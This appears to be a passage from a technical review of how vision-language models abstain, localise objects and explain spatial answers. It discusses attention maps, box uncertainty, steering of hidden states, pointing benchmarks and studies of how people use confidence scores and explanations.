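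*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested models on exam questions and long documents rather than spatial relations, but its results help explain which gaps models miss in the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable exam questions, GPT-5 on 4.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B on 4.0%. A prompt that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer raised these rates to 41.7%, 37.2% and 18.2% respectively, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.0 to 6.5 percentage points.

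Even with that prompt and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better at abstaining when the question was faulty than when the image was damaged. It abstained on 78.5% of questions rewritten to ask for unavailable information. The rate was 43.3% when blur, darkness or an obstruction made the image unclear, and 26.2% when the researchers had masked or cropped out the relevant part. A question about a mirror behind a wardrobe is more like the last two cases, because nothing in its wording is wrong.

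Agreement between sampled answers was a poor guide to when the model should abstain on these questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each question ten times and abstain if no answer won a majority. It abstained on only 17.3% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable ones was 49.0%, compared with 60.7% for a single answer.

### What flat box positions can and cannot confirm

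A check against detected boxes can refer a question about a completely hidden object, because the detector finds no box for it. Partly hidden objects are less safe because the box may surround only the visible part, so its centre may be far from the centre of the whole object.

Perspective is a more serious problem because the boxes come from the same projection that caused the VLM's error. In the example of the two paintings, the boxes are 300 and 200 pixels wide. If the VLM's answer is that the nearer painting is larger, comparing box widths will give the same wrong answer, which will then seem to be supported by two independent methods.

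On SpatialUncertain's conflict questions, such a check, even with accurate boxes, would confirm every answer that follows apparent size and reject every answer that gives the true physical relation. For Gemini-3.0-Flash, it would confirm 68.4% of the answers, all of them wrong, and reject the 22.6% that are right. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but the result follows from how the benchmark defines a conflict.

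Depth has the same difficulty. A large box may belong to a near object or to a big one, so a bus far down the road can have a larger box than a child close to the camera. Height in the image isn't a reliable guide to real height either. If two mugs stand on a long table below the camera, the farther one is higher in the image. When the vertical distance between the box centres is greater than the horizontal distance, the farther mug counts as "above" the nearer one under Imran and Lee's rule, although both stand at the same height.

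Imran and Lee don't claim to verify size or depth, and they leave 3D reasoning from single images to future work. Their check is more reliable for left and right as the viewer sees them, because those relations depend on positions in the image. For size, the check would have to multiply each box's length by an estimate of the object's distance. In the example, assuming the nearer painting is correctly placed at 2 m, this gives the right order as long as the farther one is estimated to be more than 3 m away.

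The counter-questions from RECAP and the mirror test don't solve the problem. A model that judges by apparent size can consistently say that the nearer painting is larger and the farther one is not, and mirroring the image doesn't change how large either appears. A photograph taken from nearer the other painting can reverse which one looks larger, so a system could compare the answers from both positions and reject them if they disagree. This rule would have rejected GPT-5-mini's answers for 30 of the 35 pairs of real objects, and at least one answer was wrong for each of those 30.

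## Why a score for an answer does not explain the answer

A confidence score estimates whether a whole answer is right. A localised explanation identifies the image region, object, word or processing step that produced the answer, which the score doesn't do. Suppose two answers both have a score of 0.2. In the first, the model mistook a cushion for the cat. In the second, it located a woman and her cup correctly but used the viewer's left and right when the question asked for the woman's. The low score is a good reason to have a person check both answers, but it is little help in fixing the model, because the first error calls for better object recognition and the second for a clearer question or different training.

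Knowing that the model used the right part of the picture doesn't settle whether its answer is right either. Each cell of the table gives an example.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right place | The model locates the cat and the laptop and answers "left" | The model locates the woman and the cup in her left hand, but says the cup is on her right because it is on the right of the picture |
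| Wrong place | The model locates a vase instead of the mug, but answers "on the table" because mugs usually are | The model takes a cushion for the cat and puts the cat on the wrong side of the laptop |

Research on VLMs has found many cases in the top right and bottom left cells, so answering one question does not reliably answer the other.

### Attention maps and right answers

When a VLM computes a token, its attention layers give each patch of the image a weight, and an attention map shows those weights over the image. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer is more reliable when the weights are concentrated in one spot. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is present, 1,000 about counting, 1,000 about spatial relations and 90 open-ended ones.

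Two numbers described the shape of each attention map: how many separate clusters the strongest attention forms, and how widely the attention is spread (its entropy). Over the 3,090 samples, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for the spread. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness. When all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time.

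The models need the patches they attend to. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues give no figure for masking random patches, so part of the drop may come from losing any 30% of the image. Still, a model can depend on a region and misread it. In one example, PaliGemma focused its attention tightly on a dog wearing a red collar but answered "no" when asked whether the dog had one. In another, the attention formed three clusters for a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%.

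Attention was fairly often focused on the relevant objects in wrong answers (15%) and scattered in right ones (22%). These shares don't show how well focused attention predicts a right answer, because the paper doesn't report the share of right answers with focused attention. If that share were also 15%, an answer with focused attention would be no more likely to be right than any other. If it were 60%, and 70% of all answers were right, an answer with focused attention would be right about 90% of the time.

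The near-zero correlations also show less than the paper's title suggests. Both measures describe the shape of the attention, not its position, so a tight cluster on the wrong object gets the same values as one on the right object. The best shape also depends on the question. One cluster may be ideal for finding a chair, but a question about two objects far apart may need two clusters, and a question about the weather may need attention across the whole picture. Pooling these questions can cancel out correlations that exist within each kind of question.

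In one of the paper's own tests, attention was more informative. A neural network given LLaVA's attention to all 576 patches in each of 32 layers predicted whether LLaVA's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725, compared with 0.784 for agreement among ten samples. Some of the network's performance may come from recognising which kinds of question are hard. Simpler classifiers using 11 features of the attention maps were only 52 to 55% accurate, which the paper calls near chance. This is near chance only if the test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. PaliGemma was right 78.6% of the time overall, so predicting "right" for every answer would have been 78.6% accurate.

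Other figures need checking. The paper lists classifiers on hidden states as its best predictors, but gives them the same AUROCs on two very different benchmarks, one with 1,000 yes/no questions and one with 90 open-ended ones: 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL. Three matches to three decimal places are very unlikely, so at least one set of scores is probably a copying error. Qwen2-VL's overall accuracy of 28.8% is also surprisingly low for a test in which a third of the questions were yes/no. If some of its errors were answers in the wrong format, its attention to the image could hardly have predicted them. Mann and colleagues' ICLR abstract bases the same correlation on more than 50,000 samples instead of 3,090.

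All three models are also old and fairly small, and Mann and colleagues say that attention and correctness may be more closely linked in larger models. Their results are a good reason not to accept an answer merely because its attention map looks tidy, but they don't show that attention contains no information about correctness.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) partly explains models' answers by measuring which parts of the image they attend to. On questions with a marked region of evidence, the models' deeper layers gave that region more attention than the rest of the image, whether or not the answer was right. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same pattern when it tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on altered pictures, such as animals with three legs. The model attended to the altered part but still miscounted, apparently because it relied on what such animals normally look like.

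### Right answers from badly placed boxes

SpatialCORE starts from the opposite case, in which the model gives the right answer but points to the wrong place. In the earlier example of the lamp and the girl from Sultan and colleagues, the model answered correctly but drew poor boxes. Rewarding only the final answer during training would reinforce those boxes too.

Sultan and colleagues also measure how uncertain the model is about each box. The model writes a box as four coordinates, digit by digit, and each digit has a probability distribution with some entropy. The uncertainty of a box is

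H = (average entropy of the digits) / log 10

where the average is taken within each coordinate first and then over the four coordinates, and any value above 1 counts as 1. H is 0 if the model considers only one option for every digit, and 1 if all ten digits are equally likely each time. If it is split evenly between two digits each time, H is 0.30.

H doesn't measure how far off a box might be. Coordinates run from 0 to 1,000. If the model outputs 437 with full certainty in the first two digits and none in the last, that coordinate has an uncertainty of 0.33, although its possible values all lie within 1% of the image's width. The uncertainty is also 0.33 when only the first digit is uncertain, but then the edge of the box could be almost anywhere.

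Before training, H had a correlation of +0.38 with the overlap between the model's boxes and the reference boxes, so the model tended to be more uncertain about its better boxes. After training, the correlation was −0.42. The quarter of boxes with the lowest uncertainty had an average overlap of 77%, compared with 36% for the quarter with the highest. Average uncertainty fell from 92% to 74%, and accuracy on the same test questions rose from 44% to 48%.

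The reference boxes come from Grounding DINO, so the overlap partly measures how well the model learned to imitate that detector. But Sultan and colleagues checked 262 of the detector's boxes by hand and found that 251 marked the intended object.

The gain in accuracy is modest, and only part of it comes from the boxes. On the full test set, accuracy was 43.9% before training, 45.9% after reinforcement learning without the reward for boxes, and 48.5% with it. When the researchers removed, relabelled or moved 40% of the reference boxes, accuracy was 46.7%, only 0.8 points higher than without the reward. On questions that require a viewpoint other than the camera's, the model trained with boxes got 31.9% right, and the one trained without them got 36.6%.

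A model's boxes and answers can also improve together without the model using the boxes to choose its answer. One way to test this would be to move a box in the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Position information that has no effect on the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, ran a test of this kind on the hidden states of ten open models. They asked in which quarter of a picture an object lies, with four lettered options. For each layer and each quarter, they averaged the hidden states at the object's name to get a vector C. They then changed the hidden state h in one layer to

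h + 5 · (C for the target quarter − C for the object's actual quarter)

and recorded how often the model's preferred option changed to the target. To allow for the disturbance itself, they subtracted the rate for a random change of the same size.

When the prompt asked only for a letter, the change had almost no effect in the first layers. The effect was strongest at layer 16 of 28 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the change switched 16% of answers to the target, and at layer 12 of 30 for Janus-Pro-7B, where it switched 33%. Wang and Xu rely on earlier work for the claim that the first layers already contain the object's position. If that is correct, a classifier can read the position from an early layer where it doesn't yet influence the answer.

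The effect also depended on the prompt. With "Let's think step by step", it fell below one percentage point in eight of the ten models. When the prompt instead told the model to describe where it sees the object, the effect was positive in all ten. For Janus-Pro-7B, the paper reports that the effect was 5.8 times as large with this visual prompt as with the letter-only prompt, but it measures both at the layer where the visual prompt works best. At each prompt's own best layer, the effects are 40% and 33%.

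Step-by-step reasoning does not necessarily erase the object's position. Wang and Xu measured how steering the hidden state affected the scores of the four answer letters when the model was about to write its reasoning, so they could detect only an immediate effect. When they steered it just before the answer letter in three models, the steering again raised the target option's score. When they let the models write out their reasoning, steering towards a wrong quarter lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three models that had seemed unaffected.

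Janus-Pro-7B had the opposite result. Its preferred next letter responded most strongly to the change, but the accuracy of its written answers didn't fall. Researchers who intervene inside a model can therefore find a place that affects its next token but not the answer the user reads.

Some explanations are very specific. In InternVL3-8B, switching off a single attention head in layer 27 restored 6 percentage points of the effect that step-by-step prompting had suppressed, while switching off any other head in that layer restored no more than 2. A search in LLaVA-OneVision-7B found no comparable head. Results like these describe a model's average behavior over about 100 to 200 questions, so they may not explain its answer to a particular question, such as one about a cat and a laptop.

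### Answering and pointing

Asking a model to point would be a simpler way to test whether it can locate something. Chen and colleagues did this for 14 household robot tasks in BEHAVIOR-Spatial. The models answered 1,082 multiple-choice questions and, for 1,240 instructions, marked the point where the robot should act. A point counts as correct if it lies within the target region.

| Model | Questions answered correctly (%) | Points in the right place (%) |
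|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2 | 44.8 |
| Molmo2-4B | 53.0 | 26.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 50.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.4 | 38.6 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 33.5 | 34.1 |

Chen and colleagues point out that the ranking of the two Molmo2 models reverses between the two tasks. The 4B model is ahead by 3 points on the questions, and the 8B model is ahead by 18 points on pointing. The first gap could be due to chance, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the 8B model was ahead by 6 points on the benchmark's general questions about single images. The comparison still shows that two models can be about equally good at answering and very different at pointing.

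The comparison between Gemma 3-4B and Molmo2-4B is more convincing. Gemma scores 19.5 points lower on the questions but 7.3 points higher on pointing. Someone choosing between them by their answers would pick Molmo2, which is worse at marking the target.

These are averages for whole models, and the questions and pointing instructions differ. They don't measure how often a model answers correctly about a picture and then points to the wrong object in it. Measuring that would require asking for both an answer and a point on each picture, then counting each of the four combinations of right and wrong.

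### Checks that explain part of an error

Some confidence scores come with a partial reason. RECAP can report that the model affirmed both "left of" and "right of", and a detector can show that its box for the dog is to the right of its box for the person. A reviewer can then go straight to the relation or object in doubt.

Neither check shows what the VLM computed. A model might affirm two opposite relations because it tends to say "yes", because it confused which object the question was about, or because it didn't detect the relation. The detector's boxes come from a separate system, so the VLM may have located both objects correctly and made its mistake later. The feature importances from Imran and Lee's XGBoost classifier explain the VLM even less, because they describe how the classifier uses its four inputs across many answers.

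A VLM can also write its own explanation, but a convincing one may accompany a wrong answer. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, therefore score the explanation in two ways:

visual fidelity = (details confirmed in the image) / (details checked)

contrastiveness = P(explanation supports the chosen answer) / Σ P(explanation supports each option)

GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes/no questions about the image and answers them to measure visual fidelity, the share of details that are correct. A separate language model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option, which gives the contrastiveness. In one example, a VLM answers that a photograph was taken at noon and mentions a clock and the position of the sun. Half the details are correct, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", so contrastiveness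 is 0.57. The product of the two scores, 0.29, is a reason not to trust the answer.

These scores use an explanation to estimate whether the answer is right. They best separated right answers from wrong ones on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common sense, where the product averaged 0.30 higher for right answers. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind and low-vision people, the average difference was only 0.06, and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged higher than its right ones.

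A consistent spatial mistake can pass both checks. If the model explains that the cup is on the woman's right because it is in the right half of the picture, both scores would be high, because the cup is in the right half and the explanation clearly supports "right" over "left". But a reader who knows that the woman is facing the camera can see the mistake from the explanation.

### How people use scores and explanations

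*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether scores or explanations help people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer. In the study, 72 participants each made 40 predictions about whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. After each prediction, they could keep their own or use the AI's. Only some participants saw the AI's confidence, worded as "correct N times out of 10".

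Participants who saw the AI's confidence used its predictions more often when the confidence was high, while those who didn't see it used them about equally often at all confidence levels. But seeing the confidence did not make the final decisions more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%. Even when the AI's confidence was low, the participants were less accurate than the AI, so rejecting those predictions did not help them.

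Spatial questions are different because people who can see the picture rarely get them wrong, so a good confidence score can direct reviewers to the answers they are able to correct. Another difference is that the AI in the income study was well calibrated. People relied more on its high-confidence predictions, so showing reviewers an overconfident VLM's scores could lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

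In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction. The chart had no clear effect on when they used the AI or on their accuracy, but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The chart also gave no direct measure of how likely the AI was to be wrong.

Later research has had mixed results. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, describes one study in which explanations made people less likely to ignore good advice, and others in which explanations could reduce overreliance on AI for complex problems. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a study in which overstating an AI's confidence made the joint decisions more accurate. That could happen when an AI is better than its users and they are too reluctant to follow it. The finding applies poorly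 to people checking an AI's answers about left and right, because the person is usually better at those.

The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its presence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems. Confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The study also cites earlier work in which explanations helped most when they showed where the AI might be failing.

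In the user study by He and colleagues, the most relevant one to VLMs, participants judged whether a VLM's answer was right without seeing the image, as a blind user would. Adding the product of the two quality scores to the explanation made their judgements 11.1 percentage points more accurate and reduced how often they believed a wrong answer by 15.4 points. This is a reason to show users both the explanation and a score for its quality.

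None of these studies tested answers about spatial relations. A direct test would show reviewers the same VLM answers with a confidence score, with the detected boxes, with both, or with neither. It would then compare how many wrong answers they accept and how many right ones they reject. The test should include some reviewers who cannot see the image, because boxes drawn on it would not help them.

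### Accepting answers and repairing the model

A system that must either accept an answer or refer it for review needs a score, because its developers can set a threshold on the score and measure the error rate on labelled examples. An attention map or bounding box must be turned into a number before it can be used this way, and that number then has to predict errors as well as any other score. Agreement among sampled answers may be a good reason to accept an answer even if nobody can say which part of the model produced it.

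Localisation becomes useful once a team has collected the model's errors and wants to reduce them. The team can ask the model to mark both objects in each picture it got wrong. If the marks are in the wrong place, an enlarged crop or an object detector may help. If they are in the right place, a better detector won't help, and the team should look at the wording, the viewpoint or how the model gets from positions to an answer.

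Chen and colleagues show how supplying the target's location can separate these faults. Their basic robot controller went for the correct target in 41.6% of trials with new layouts. A version trained with a dot marking the target did so in 60.3% of trials when the simulator placed the dot, and in 48.8% when the VLM Qwen3.5-4B placed it. The VLM's dots therefore provided more than a third of the gain that the simulator's dots did.

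In familiar layouts with a changed instruction, the dot raised the rate from 16.1% to 38.0%, but the robot still committed to a wrong object or location in 43.9% of trials. Finding the target was only part of the problem, because the controller had learned to connect each layout with a particular action and often repeated it even when the dot marked the correct target.
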